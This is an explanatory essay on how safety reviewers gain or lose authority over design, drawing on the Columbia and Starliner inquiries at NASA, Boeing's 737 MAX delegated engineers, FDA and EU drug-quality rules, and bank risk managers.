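Safety staff stayed silent largely because of how their work was funded. The shuttle programme, whose managers had to meet a budget and a schedule, bought safety services from NASA's regional centres. It therefore decided how much checking it received, and the people who did the checking depended on it for their jobs. Reporting lines also overlapped, so that one official at the Johnson Space Center both advised the programme on safety and ran a pre-launch safety review for headquarters. That official had to give an independent opinion of their own work.

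The safety staff also knew less than the engineers they were checking, because they could not do detailed analysis themselves. They could either approve the programme engineers' work or argue in a committee where the other side "almost always has more information". Aghion and Tirole's model predicts this kind of rubber-stamping.

Some engineers worried about the foam, and a group called the Debris Assessment Team asked for pictures of the wing in orbit. Managers thought the pictures unnecessary and refused. The team then had to prove that the damage was dangerous without the pictures that could have shown it. It used a computer model called Crater, although the foam was about 400 times larger than the objects Crater could reliably model. Foam had struck shuttles for 22 years without destroying one, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem.

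After the shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, a presidential commission recommended a safety office with "direct authority" across the agency and independence from its programmes. NASA created the office but left most safety staff dependent on the programmes for funding. Government auditors criticised this arrangement in 1990, and a review team again found too little independence in 1999. In 2002 a task force suggested giving an independent safety group one of three "keys" needed for a launch. The deaths of seven astronauts and a public inquiry had been a severe external penalty, but they had led only to a safety office with little power.

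The programme also controlled its own waivers. NASA's list of critical items had 4,222 entries for failures that would destroy the shuttle and kill the crew, and 3,233 of these had waivers. NASA granted such a waiver when it could not redesign or replace a part. That may often have been reasonable, but more than 36% of the waivers had gone ten years without review.

### The submarine programme as a model

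The Columbia board looked for organisations that ran dangerous technology with few accidents, and took the US Navy as its main model. Two months after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963, the Navy started a programme called SUBSAFE to prevent flooding. The Navy limited how deep a submarine could dive and how it could manoeuvre until a new certification showed that it was safe. The Debris Assessment Team had faced the opposite burden of proof, having to show that the shuttle was unsafe.

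Under the Navy's SUBSAFE rules, a programme manager who wants to depart from a requirement needs approval from both the organisation with final authority over technical requirements and the one that verifies compliance. The programme manager does not control safety funding, and the Navy grants few waivers. NASA also had clear written requirements, but its managers could waive them more easily.

The board also drew a lesson from Naval Reactors, which is responsible for the Navy's nuclear propulsion. Its director serves for at least eight years, and its staff record the reasons behind every technical requirement. The specifiers, who own the requirements, are themselves responsible for safety and do not leave it to a separate group of inspectors. The board wanted NASA to have specifiers with the same responsibility.

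The evidence suggests but does not prove that this structure prevents accidents. Naval reactors had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The board also cited the Aerospace Corporation, which independently checks rockets for the US Air Force from the first design requirements to launch. Its work had helped reduce the failure rate to 2.9%, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. Neither comparison isolates the effect of who owns the requirements, because the Navy's fleet had far more operating experience than the shuttle, and the Air Force may have used better-proven rockets than commercial customers did.

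The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA set up an "independent Technical Engineering Authority" responsible for technical requirements, with sole power to grant waivers to them (R7.5-1). The authority would write the standards, own the hazard-reporting system, analyse risks across the whole shuttle and independently verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would also "decide what is and is not an anomalous event", which would have let it overrule the managers who treated foam as routine. The board's *Recommendations* made a detailed plan for the authority a condition of the next shuttle flight and asked NASA to report to Congress each year on its progress.

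### Three hundred waivers and one signature

In late 2004, NASA gave its chief engineer, Rex Geveden, authority over the agency's technical requirements. The shuttle could not fly without his signature on its certificate of flight readiness. Earlier chief engineers had advised the head of NASA and often had little influence. *Risky Business*, a May 2005 article in Government Executive, describes how the new arrangement worked as the agency prepared to launch the shuttle Discovery.

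He could not review everything himself, so he issued "warrants" to 44 experts, 29 of whom covered the shuttle. Each could make technical decisions about a particular system or discipline, such as thermal analysis, without asking him first. They worked alongside project managers, but their funding came from separate accounts.

In April 2005 about 300 waiver requests were still waiting for Geveden or his delegates, and people inside NASA expected the paperwork to delay the launch. Government Executive contrasted these requests with some 6,000 waivers associated with Columbia. The comparison shows that the workload had become manageable, with about ten requests for each of the 29 shuttle experts if they shared them equally. It does not show that the authority had abolished 95% of the waivers, because the 300 were unfinished requests before one flight and the 6,000 appear to be an accumulated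 total. The board's count of 3,233 waivers covered only the most critical items.

Some people at NASA complained privately about the time this took. Wayne Hale, who chaired the shuttle's mission management team, said publicly that the experts were providing "a serious independent engineering evaluation". Within two years of an accident, a group of reviewers had gained control of requirements and waivers, and the power to veto a launch.

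### A simulation of success and collapse

NASA asked a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, including the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, how to tell whether the new authority was working. In *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005) began by listing about 250 ways the authority could fail, which fell into four groups: it might approve something unsafe, forbid something safe, take too long, or make good decisions that had no effect on the design. The researchers counted excessive caution and slowness as dangers partly because both would reduce support for the authority.

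They then built a system dynamics model, a computer simulation of how quantities raise or lower each other over time. In a simple version, a run of successful launches makes managers complacent, so they cut spending on safety. Risk rises, but the cuts seem harmless because an accident may not follow for years. The full version had nine connected parts, including the launch rate, the skills of the safety staff, the ageing of the shuttle and the credibility of the authority. The researchers based it on accident reports, interviews with current and former employees, NASA's plan for the authority and their own experience of the agency.

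They ran the simulation 200 times, each time randomly varying the features of the authority within 30% of a baseline. The runs produced two patterns.

In more than 75% of the runs, the authority kept its influence. Its effectiveness and credibility rose quickly to a maximum, slipped as people began to think of safety as a solved problem, and then settled at a level that kept risk low for a long time. In the remaining runs, the authority had some combination of too little money, staff and support, and its credibility rose briefly and then collapsed. Once its credibility fell past a certain point, each loss led to further losses. Accidents became frequent and NASA spent more on safety analysis, but by then the experts had too little standing to use it. Overwhelmed with problems, they issued many waivers so that the shuttle could keep flying.

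In the second pattern the authority still has every formal right it started with, but overload has turned it into a rubber stamp.

The 75% figure depends on the baseline and the 30% range that the researchers chose, so it is not an estimate of NASA's chance of success. Nobody could test the model against similar authorities at NASA, because there had been none. NASA's chief engineer also funded part of the work. The model's value is in the mechanism it describes and its suggestions about what to watch.

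| Possible warning sign | What happened in the simulation | Use as an early warning |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulated waivers | The number became significant only once risk was already rising fast | Poor |
| Incidents under investigation | The number rose earlier, as experts ran out of time and began to cut corners | Better, if people report problems to the experts |
| Quality of recruits | The best engineers would want to join only while the authority had prestige | Promising |

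Dulac and colleagues also found a weakness in NASA's plan. The warrant holders had their own budgets, but their information could still come from people without that financial independence. They relied on helpers called "trusted agents", who also worked for the projects under review, and other employees outside the authority did much of the safety analysis.

The team later interviewed 44 NASA employees and built a second model, of the development of new spacecraft. *Demonstration of a New Dynamic Approach to Risk Analysis* (Dulac, Owens and colleagues, 2007) found that giving safety staff more power over decisions greatly improved safety and slightly worsened cost and schedule. Giving safety work a higher priority early in development lowered costs because engineers had less to redo. Enforcing the schedule aggressively changed the completion time by less than 2% but greatly harmed safety.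 These results come from a simulation, but they support the view that reviewers' criteria burden builders least at the start of a project.

### NASA revises the authority

The network of warrant holders did not last long. Michael Griffin became NASA's administrator in April 2005, and after Discovery's flight that summer he and the chief engineer moved technical authority into the agency's existing engineering departments. Authority passed from the directors of NASA's centres to their engineering managers and to a chief engineer for each project. The people with authority over requirements were closer to the work and had more staff for analysis, which addressed one weakness in the simulation. But NASA gave up a separate group that had no other job to protect.

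In *The Role of Governance*, an article for NASA staff, Griffin defended keeping two chains of command that met only at the top of the agency. Programme managers want to finish on time and within budget, while engineers want to do things perfectly. He argued that one of these aims will always dominate unless the two chains are separate, so separation protects projects from perfectionism as well as protecting engineers from schedule pressure.

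His example was the shuttle flight STS-121 in 2006. Programme managers decided to launch, but the engineering and safety side appealed because foam might still come off one part of the fuel tank. The dispute went to Griffin when nobody below him could settle it. He allowed the launch, and the crew returned safely. The reviewers had still made the head of the agency hear the case and take responsibility for the decision. Under R7.5-1 as the board wrote it, the authority would have verified launch readiness independently, but in practice it had a strong right to escalate.

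A good outcome does not show that Griffin was right, just as earlier safe landings had not shown that foam was harmless. But the case illustrates how much depends on the administrator, because an appeal to the top works only if the person there will listen and has time to understand the problem.

NASA still has the separate funding and ownership of waivers that the board recommended, but not the single body that would have held them all. According to the agency's current description, *Office of Chief Engineer*, NASA divides technical authority among engineering, safety and medical officials, who each approve changes and waivers to the requirements in their own field. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* says these officials are funded independently of any programme or project. But the programme manager "remains responsible for the safe conduct" of the work.

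### Starliner and the loss of inside knowledge

In June 2024 two NASA astronauts flew to the International Space Station in Starliner, a capsule Boeing built under a fixed-price contract. As it approached the station, five thrusters failed and the capsule could no longer move forward. Controllers recovered four of them, and it docked. After a long argument about whether the capsule could bring the crew home, NASA sent it back empty. The astronauts stayed on the station for more than eight months instead of the eight days they had expected.

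The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, commended NASA's handling of the Starliner mission in its report on 2024, according to Tribou's *Watchdog panel's annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue*. The assessment a year later was much harsher. Jared Isaacman, who became NASA administrator in December 2025, released the results of an independent investigation in February 2026 and said that the "most troubling failure" was in decision-making and leadership.

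The investigators interviewed 66 people, from line engineers to senior managers. The Space Review's *We failed them* recounted that some felt they had to show that Starliner was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show that it was safe. Holding an opposing view was like "pushing a rock uphill". People shouted in meetings, and technical teams said they did not have enough time to study the data. Thrusters had failed on both earlier test flights, and NASA had accepted the risk without determining whether the thrusters could withstand the heat.

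These accounts closely resemble the one from 2003, even though NASA now had officials with separate funding and formal authority over requirements. But unlike the Debris Assessment Team, which never got its pictures, the sceptics in 2024 eventually got the outcome they wanted, and the crew came home on another spacecraft.

NASA's lack of knowledge was probably a bigger problem than any lack of formal rights. According to *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026), Isaacman said that NASA's "limited-touch" approach to the contract had left it without the understanding it needed to certify the capsule. Dulac and colleagues had simulated a similar problem in the shuttle programme in 2005. In their model, hiring more contractors barely changed risk until NASA could no longer oversee them properly, and then risk rose steeply. The Starliner investigators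 also blamed a wish to keep two companies able to carry crews, which gave NASA its own reason to want Starliner to succeed.

NASA's summary of the safety panel's report on 2025 lists technical authority among the agency's biggest challenges, along with its workforce, budgets and methods of buying spacecraft. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* reported that cuts would reduce NASA's staff to its smallest size since 1960, and that contracts for services had blurred who was accountable for safety. In October 2026 the panel, which can only advise, was preparing to recommend that NASA re-examine its plans for Artemis IV, a mission to land astronauts on the Moon, according to *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (2026).

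### Boeing's engineers sign for the regulator

Boeing's airliners come under a different system. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American aircraft, but it does not have enough engineers to check every part of a new design, so US law allows it to delegate some of the work. A Boeing employee with delegated authority examines a drawing, analysis or test result and approves it on the FAA's behalf if it complies with the agency's rules.

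The FAA once individually appointed the Boeing engineers who reviewed designs on its behalf, and they dealt directly with the agency. In 2009 Boeing received an Organization Designation Authorization, which let the company choose and manage these engineers. By the time of the 737 MAX there were about 1,500 of them, while the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had fewer than 50 staff.

The FAA has good reason to delegate. A Boeing engineer who has worked on flight controls for 20 years will notice things that a visiting official would miss, and if the FAA insisted on signing everything itself, it would have to sign much of it unread. But delegation makes the FAA depend on people whose salaries and promotions come from the company under review.

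### How the 737 MAX software escaped challenge

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the aircraft's nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved part of the tail to push the nose down. On one flight in October 2018 and another in March 2019, a faulty reading from a single sensor triggered MCAS, which pushed the nose down repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

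The US House transportation committee published its final report on the Boeing 737 MAX in September 2020. According to the report, Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, and it had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required such training. This external penalty gave Boeing a financial reason to avoid drawing a regulator's attention to anything new in the aircraft.

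At a meeting in 2013, Boeing staff noted that describing MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and more training. They decided to present it outside the company as an addition to an existing function called speed trim. A Boeing engineer with delegated authority agreed.

Boeing then made the software more powerful. At first it worked only at high speed, needed two kinds of sensor reading to activate, and could move the tail by 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, where it could move the tail by 2.5 degrees based on one sensor's reading. That March, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA group responsible for training agreed without knowing about the expansion.

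Some people at Boeing had seen signs of danger. In a 2012 simulator test, a company pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and called the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. FAA rules do not allow a single failure to have a catastrophic effect, so a more realistic assumption could have ruled out a design that relied on one sensor. The House committee found that several engineers with delegated authority knew about the test and that nobody told the FAA. In 2015 another Boeing engineer asked in an email whether the software was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing did not change the design.

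In 2019, aviation authorities from several countries examined the certification and concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. The FAA could have withheld approval of the whole aircraft, but it had no reason to do so over a function that looked like a small change to an old one.

### Pressure on the delegated engineers

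Boeing surveyed its delegated engineers in 2016. The House committee reported that 39% of those who responded had perceived undue pressure and that 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported it. The survey does not show how often engineers approved a design they thought unsafe. But engineers who fear for their careers may also ask fewer questions, which a survey would not record.

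There was also pressure inside the FAA. The committee described two cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own specialists. One was about protecting the MAX's rudder cables from engine debris, and the other was about protecting the 787, a larger Boeing airliner, from lightning. A Boeing engineer who took a disagreement to the FAA could not be sure that the agency would support its own experts.

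Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each person a manufacturer selects for delegated work, and the law forbids supervisors to interfere with them. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including those that can act on the controls without a pilot's command. Before the FAA can delegate approval of a critical new feature, it must examine the assumptions about pilots' behaviour that the feature relies on. The law left the engineers who do delegated work at Boeing employed by the company. It also didn't adopt the European requirement that a manufacturer have its designs checked independently.

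The Act created a panel of outside experts, which published its findings in February 2024. Boeing had by then changed how it managed its delegated engineers, and the experts thought this had reduced the opportunities for interference. Retaliation was still possible, particularly through decisions about pay and the order of layoffs. The experts also found a "disconnect" between what senior managers said about safety and what other employees experienced. In January 2024, a fuselage panel had blown out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted the bolts securing it.

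In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of about $3.1 million against Boeing for safety violations between September 2023 and February 2024. Among other things, it alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague with delegated FAA authority to sign off a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, although the colleague had judged that the aircraft did not comply. The allegation suggests that the law has not removed the pressure, but that such cases now reach the FAA, which heard nothing about the 2012 simulator test.

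The FAA renewed its delegation to Boeing for three years from June 2025. In late September 2025 it also allowed Boeing to resume issuing final airworthiness certificates for some new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, work the FAA had taken back for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. Boeing and FAA staff then issued the certificates in alternate weeks, so the FAA continued to see finished aircraft regularly.

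### Who paid, who owned the requirements and who could overrule

| Reviewers | Who paid them | Who owned the requirements | Who could overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA safety staff before 2003 | Largely the programmes they checked | The shuttle programme, including waivers | The programme's managers |
| NASA warrant holders in 2005 | Separate accounts outside the programme | The chief engineer and his delegates | The administrator |
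| NASA technical authorities since the revision | Budgets outside the programme | Engineering, safety and medical officials, each in their own field | The administrator, after appeals at lower levels |
| Boeing's delegated engineers during the MAX programme | Boeing | The FAA | FAA managers formally, and Boeing managers through pay and careers |
| Boeing's delegated engineers since the 2020 law | Boeing | The FAA | FAA managers, while the law forbids interference by Boeing |

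On paper, Boeing's delegated engineers had more power than NASA's safety staff had in 2003, because the company needed their approvals. But they applied rules that others had written, and they worked for the same company as the people seeking approval. NASA's warrant holders had independent funding and owned the requirements, which makes them the clearest case here of reviewers gaining design authority. They held it in that form for only about a year, too short a time to tell whether it made the shuttle safer.

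Neither separate funding nor knowledge is enough to give reviewers authority over a design. NASA's technical authorities had separate funding in 2024, yet engineers with doubts about Starliner still felt that the burden of proof was on them. Boeing's delegated engineers understood the MAX far better than the FAA did, but they still lacked that authority.

In both fatal cases, the builders also decided how to classify the problem. Shuttle managers classed foam strikes as maintenance, and Boeing presented MCAS as a change to speed trim. Builders and reviewers both used these categories, and classifying the problems this way kept them from people who might have stopped them. These were contests over diagnosis of the kind Abbott described. At NASA, R7.5-1 would have given the diagnosis to the engineering authority. The 2020 law is narrower and, for aircraft, requires Boeing to disclose what a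 critical system can do so that the FAA can judge for itself whether the system is new.

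## What does a legal right to reject give quality staff in drug companies?

Federal law gives quality staff in American drug factories a veto, so they do not depend on a sympathetic chief executive to grant one. The rule dates from 1978 and appears in *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. Section 211.22 requires a manufacturer to have a quality control unit with the authority to approve or reject ingredients, containers, labels, half-finished material and finished drugs. The unit must also approve or reject every procedure and specification that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. (A specification lists the tests a material must pass, such as how quickly a tablet dissolves.) The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces the rule by inspecting factories.

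The quality unit can veto both a product's release and the requirements that other people draft. This is more authority than Microsoft's security advisors had, since executives there could accept a risk and release the product anyway.

### One batch of tablets

Suppose a company makes a batch of blood-pressure tablets. The active ingredient arrives in drums, which stay in quarantine until the quality unit has tested samples and released them. During production the mixer breaks down. The operators restart it and mix the powder for ten minutes longer than the written procedure allows, a deviation they must record and justify. The quality unit could reject the powder at this point, but the early test results look normal and the company presses the tablets.

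The laboratory then finds that the tablets dissolve too slowly to meet the specification. The regulation therefore requires rejection, and neither the production manager nor the quality unit can waive this. The manager may propose grinding up the tablets and pressing them again, but the quality unit must approve this, and the new tablets must pass the same test. The unit would also have to approve rewriting the specification to fit the tablets. If the tablets had passed, the unit would have had to judge whether the extra mixing mattered.

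The company must also investigate the failure and any other batches or drugs that the same fault may have affected, even if they are already on sale. At least once a year it must review each drug's records, including those of rejected batches, to decide whether the specification or the manufacturing method should change. A rejected batch can therefore lead to a new design, but the regulation does not put the quality unit in charge of the redesign.

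### Two other legal roles for reviewers

A different regulation covers laboratory studies, often on animals, that test a drug's safety before companies try it in people. Section 58.35, which FindLaw reproduces, requires a laboratory to have a quality assurance unit that monitors each study and assures management that the methods, equipment and records comply with the rules. The unit inspects and reports, but it does not approve the study.

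The law makes this unit more independent than its counterpart in the factory. It must be "entirely separate from and independent of" the people who direct and carry out the study, whereas section 211.22 does not cover who sets the factory quality staff's budget or pay. But the unit has no veto, unlike the factory's quality staff. It probably lacks one because FDA's own scientists assess the safety studies when a company applies to sell a drug, whereas nobody from the agency normally examines each batch of tablets.

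The European Union gives the decision to release a batch to a named individual. According to *Will the EU Concept of the QP spread the World?*, every company licensed to manufacture medicines in the EU must appoint at least one Qualified Person, and a directive sets out the education and experience required. Under the European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), the Qualified Person must certify each finished batch before the company can sell it. The certificate goes into a register that the authorities can consult for at least five years.

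The annex lists 21 matters that the Qualified Person is responsible for, from the supply chain of the active ingredient to open complaints. Nobody could check all of these personally for a drug that passes through factories in several countries. The Qualified Person may therefore delegate the tasks and rely on the company's quality system, but should have continuing assurance that this reliance is well founded. In the example above, a Qualified Person could certify the tablets despite the extra ten minutes of mixing if a risk assessment found its effect negligible, but not if the tablets failed their registered specification.

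| Reviewer | What the reviewer checks | Power | What the rules demand of the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| US quality control unit | Materials, batches, procedures and specifications | Approves or rejects | Written responsibilities and procedures, which staff must follow |
| US quality assurance unit for laboratory studies | Safety studies | Inspects and reports to management | Complete separation from the people running the study |
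| European Qualified Person | Finished batches | Certifies each batch before sale | Education and experience set by law, and detailed knowledge of the steps certified |

A signature shows who made the decision, which should make a Qualified Person more careful than an anonymous department. But the Qualified Person acts for the manufacturer or importer that wants to sell the batch. Personal responsibility may make it easier to refuse the batch, or it may just give the company somebody to blame.

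### Who writes the specifications?

One might expect a group that can reject every batch to end up designing the product, since builders would want to know its criteria early. Drug manufacturing moved in this direction with "quality by design", which holds that a company should learn how ingredients and process settings affect a medicine, then design a process that reliably produces good batches instead of relying on tests at the end.

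The main guidelines came from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and the drug industry agree on technical standards. ICH Q8, first adopted in 2005, covers drug development, and ICH Q10, adopted in 2008, covers the company-wide quality system. FDA had been promoting similar ideas since it began overhauling its manufacturing rules in 2002. The push therefore seems to have come mainly from regulators, working with industry experts, rather than from quality units using their veto to demand a say in design.

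Under Q8, development scientists do most of the technical work. For the blood-pressure tablets, they might vary the mixing time and the size of the powder grains and measure how quickly the tablets dissolve. If regulators accept the results, the company can treat the safe combinations as a "design space" and adjust the process within it without applying for a change. The experiments might have shown in advance that the ten extra minutes of mixing were harmless and within the design space, or that they would ruin the batch.

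American law requires a drug company's quality unit to review and approve specifications and test procedures, but lets the company decide which "appropriate organizational unit" drafts them. Quality staff can therefore reject a poor specification, but they usually don't write it. For a new drug, the natural author is the development department because it has the experimental results, although a quality laboratory may well draft its own test methods. The limits applied during production should also come, where possible, from the past performance of the process, so data from development and production largely determine them.

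Quality by design can also make the final test less important. *Annex 16*, which implements Q8 and Q10, lets the Qualified Person rely on an authorised programme of "real time release testing", in which measurements made during production replace some tests on the finished drug. The Qualified Person still has to certify the batch, but more of the evidence comes from a process that development scientists designed.

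A recent case tested whether a human has to write drug specifications. Purolea Cosmetics Lab told FDA investigators that it had used AI agents to write specifications, procedures and master production records, as PharmTech (2026) reported. FDA did not object to the use of AI for drafting. In its April 2026 warning letter, it cited the company for failing to review the results and said that an authorised person from the quality unit must clear anything an AI agent produces, according to The FDA Group's *FDA Warning Letter Breakdown*. The company had also failed to validate its manufacturing process and told investigators that the AI agent had never mentioned the requirement, an omission that a quality unit can catch only if it knows the rules independently of the draft.

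### What the citation counts measure

FDA investigators list possible violations on a document called Form 483. For drug manufacturers, they most often cite section 211.22(d), which requires a company to put its quality unit's responsibilities and procedures in writing and follow them. They cited it 184 times in the 2024 fiscal year, according to figures from an FDA investigator that Eglovitch (2026) reported in *FDA official details top GMP violations*. In 2025 they cited it 243 times, which was 8.6% of all drug citations, according to GMP Insiders' *FY 2025 FDA Inspection Observations*. Failures to investigate faulty batches came second in both years.

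The rise of about a third probably does not mean that quality units got much worse in a single year, because FDA also inspected more factories. FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* gives 972 drug quality inspections for 2024 and 1,248 for 2025, so investigators cited section 211.22(d) about 19 times per 100 inspections in both years. The comparison is rough because the inspection and citation counts may not cover exactly the same inspections and, as FDA's *Inspection Observations* explains, the citation counts omit forms that investigators prepare by hand.

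The counts also don't show how many quality units lack power. An investigator can cite the same paragraph for a badly written complaints procedure and for a quality unit that managers ignore. Warning letters, which FDA sends for more serious violations, are a little more informative. *What 2025 FDA Warning Letters Tell Us About GMP Compliance* (Pazhayattil, Ingram and Bhimavarapu, 2025) reviewed 85 letters to makers of finished drugs and counted 54 citations of section 211.22, some of them for inadequate authority. But the most common violation, in 49 letters, was a failure to test whether an ingredient was what its label claimed, and without that test a quality unit's clear right to reject the wrong ingredient is of little use.

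### When the right goes unused

Two warning letters from August 2026 show how a company can keep its quality unit's legal powers on paper and still sell doubtful products. K.C. Pharmaceuticals in California made sterile over-the-counter medicines. A company tests a sterile production line with a "media fill", in which it fills containers with a liquid that feeds microbes and waits to see whether anything grows. FDA's *K.C. Pharmaceuticals, Inc. MARCS-CMS 729870* (2026) describes three failed media fills between June and November 2024, but the company kept making and releasing products. In February 2026, five days after an FDA inspection ended, it recalled everything it had made between late March and early November 2024.

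FDA had already sent the company a warning letter about similar violations in August 2023 and met with it in January 2025. The company had not kept all the promises it made at that meeting. It also decided how to investigate complaints based on which client was involved rather than how serious the complaint was. This suggests that commercial concerns influenced work that belonged to the quality unit, although FDA did not say who had made the decision.

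The second letter, FDA's *Jabil Inc. MARCS-CMS 731037* (2026), concerns a factory in Maryland that fills vials with injectable drugs for other companies. In March 2024 staff found mould on a filling line after filling a batch, and the company released the batch without an adequate investigation. In June 2025 staff found the same kind of mould on the same line, and this time the company rejected the batch. The company claimed in its investigation report that mould had never appeared there before.

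The second decision was safer for patients, but it did little to protect the next batch, because the company had not established where the mould came from. Rejection leads to a better design only if somebody finds the cause and has the power to fix it. The factory also had a dispute over design, in which engineers wanted more checking than the validation department, which decides what evidence the company needs that its equipment works. After a change to the equipment, the engineers proposed releasing smoke to see whether clean air still flowed properly over the open vials, but the department judged the test unnecessary.

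Quality staff may also know little about a batch they approve. At this factory, the record for one batch listed 12 times that operators intervened during filling, for example to remove a fallen vial, but FDA found about 200. Each intervention can contaminate the drug, so anyone who reviewed only the batch record would have badly underestimated the risk.

FDA concluded that K.C. Pharmaceuticals' quality unit could not fully exercise its "authority and/or responsibilities", and used a similar phrase about Jabil's. Because of the "and/or", this could mean that managers overruled the quality staff, that managers gave them too few people and too little money, or that the staff did poor work despite having all the authority they needed. FDA told both companies to give their units enough authority and resources, which covers the first two possibilities, but more authority would not fix poor work.

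Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic drugs, was a more extreme case. In May 2013 its American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies. It admitted selling adulterated drugs from two Indian factories, failing to file required reports and making false statements to the FDA, according to Skadden's *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement* (2013). American law counts a drug made without proper controls as adulterated even if its contents are correct. The government had also investigated the company for falsifying data, according to Reuters' *Ranbaxy pleads guilty to pay 500 mln in US settlement* (2013). Ranbaxy paid $150 million in criminal penalties and $350 million to settle civil claims.

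The rule on quality units applied to these factories because they made drugs for the American market. It did not prevent the fraud, and the company's admissions do not show whether its quality staff objected, took part or never saw the true results. According to a law firm's summary, *Ranbaxy to Pay $500 Million for cGMP Violations*, Ranbaxy kept selling an acne drug for 13 months after it had failed a stability test, which checks whether a drug lasts for its labeled shelf life. Somebody at the company had the failing result, which suggests that missing information was not the only problem.

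Quality staff, like Boeing's delegated engineers, can hold a legal power that their employer weakens from inside. A legal veto may also give managers a new reason to hide problems. Managers who can overrule a reviewer can release a batch even after the reviewer sees bad results, but when the law requires rejection, the only way to save the batch may be to keep the result out of the record. This is an extreme form of the withholding that Aghion and Tirole described.

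In the earlier battery company example, the builders had a reason to ask for the safety group's criteria only if they thought a veto would stand more than one time in three. Suppose the law guarantees that every rejection stands, but only one fault in five reaches the records that quality staff review. The builders then face a delay for only one fault in five, which is below that threshold, so they have no financial reason to involve the quality staff in the design.

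## Why do some bank risk managers shape decisions while others only report?

Two British banks gave their risk managers the same formal influence. Risk managers at one bank, which researchers called Saxon, took part in critical work throughout the organisation, while those at the other, Anglo, had little visibility outside their own specialities. *How experts gain influence* (Mikes, Hall and Millo, 2013) attributes the difference to how the two groups used their positions.

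Risk managers estimate how much a bank could lose on its loans and trades, propose limits on what lenders and traders may do, and report to top management. Banks call them the second of three lines of defence, between the business managers and the internal auditors. They don't usually have the legal veto that quality staff have in a drug factory. They also have no set specification against which to judge a loan, so their influence depends heavily on whether others in the bank listen to them.

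### Saxon and Anglo

Hall, Mikes and Millo (2015), in *How do risk managers become influential*, followed both banks from 2006 to 2011, before, during and after the financial crisis. They examined how risk managers formed and kept up personal connections with decision makers, and how the managers adopted, used and altered tools such as reports, a practice the researchers called "toolmaking". Earlier accounting research had mostly explained experts' influence by their place in the organisation and the people they knew. Hall and his co-authors thought this explanation left out tools, although they also found activities in which tools were not central.

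Saxon's risk managers were strong in four competencies, and Anglo's in only some. Saxon's team looked inside and outside the bank for important issues where they could apply their expertise ("trailblazing"). They built tools that conveyed this expertise to other people, including a quarterly risk report. They worked business managers' insights into these tools ("teamwork") but kept control of how the tools were designed and introduced. They also made sure that everyone could understand the results ("translation").

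A hypothetical bank that lends heavily to property developers shows why this combination might matter. Its risk managers could use a statistical model to estimate likely losses and send the figure to a committee. The lenders would have little reason to read it, and the chief executive might not know what to do about it. Alternatively, the risk managers could ask the lenders what signs of trouble they watch for in a developer. If the answer is the share of flats sold before building starts, the risk managers could put that figure beside the estimated losses in the quarterly report and go through both with the chief executive. By the third report, the lenders would have an explanation ready for any fall in advance sales.

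The risk managers in this example have chosen the figure that everyone discusses, and a lender planning a new loan now has to think about how the loan will look in the report. In the earlier model of when builders ask for criteria, a tool like this makes the criteria easier to meet and predict. It also gives the risk managers real authority, in Aghion and Tirole's sense, even though they have not gained a veto.

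Hall and colleagues described experts inside an organisation as competing for decision makers' attention in a marketplace for information. This explains why a technically excellent group can still have little influence. A chief executive also gets reports from finance, strategy and the business lines, and may ignore a risk report that is harder to read than the others, even if it is accurate.

Two banks are a small sample, and the researchers were explaining influence, not performance, so Saxon's risk managers could have been influential and wrong. It is also hard to tell how much of their success came from skill and how much from executives' willingness to listen, because a receptive chief executive makes it easier to introduce a tool and to get business managers to help with it. Mikes and colleagues concluded that an expert's role has to fit the organisation's strategy and structure, and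 that two of the four competencies are sometimes enough. Still, Anglo's risk managers had formal standing and lacked influence, so a better position on the organisation chart would probably not have been enough.

### How engineers learned to talk about risk

The fullest account of a tool passing from its makers into general use comes from outside banking. *The Triumph of the Humble Chief Risk Officer* (Mikes, 2014) studies a Canadian power company, which it calls Electroworks. In 1999 the company was preparing to list on the Toronto Stock Exchange, so its board decided to adopt "enterprise risk management", which means dealing with all of a company's risks through one process. The company hired four consulting firms in succession. According to the later chief risk officer, each interviewed managers, drew a map of the risks, charged a quarter of a million dollars and delivered a nice report,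 "but nothing happened".

The job then went to the head of internal audit, whom Mikes called Robert Lewis. He came from banking and knew little about what line workers and engineers did each day. He worried about a conflict of interest, because an auditor who designs a process may later have to audit it. He kept separate records for the two functions, and in meetings wore a baseball cap marked with the role he was performing.

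Lewis's team of two began with workshops. Managers voted anonymously on how much damage a risk could do, how likely it was and how strong the existing controls were. They discussed the results and voted again until they reached a consensus. The team then ranked the risks that remained after controls and plotted them on a chart. Anonymous voting probably helped, since a junior engineer could rate a control as weak without openly contradicting the manager responsible for it.

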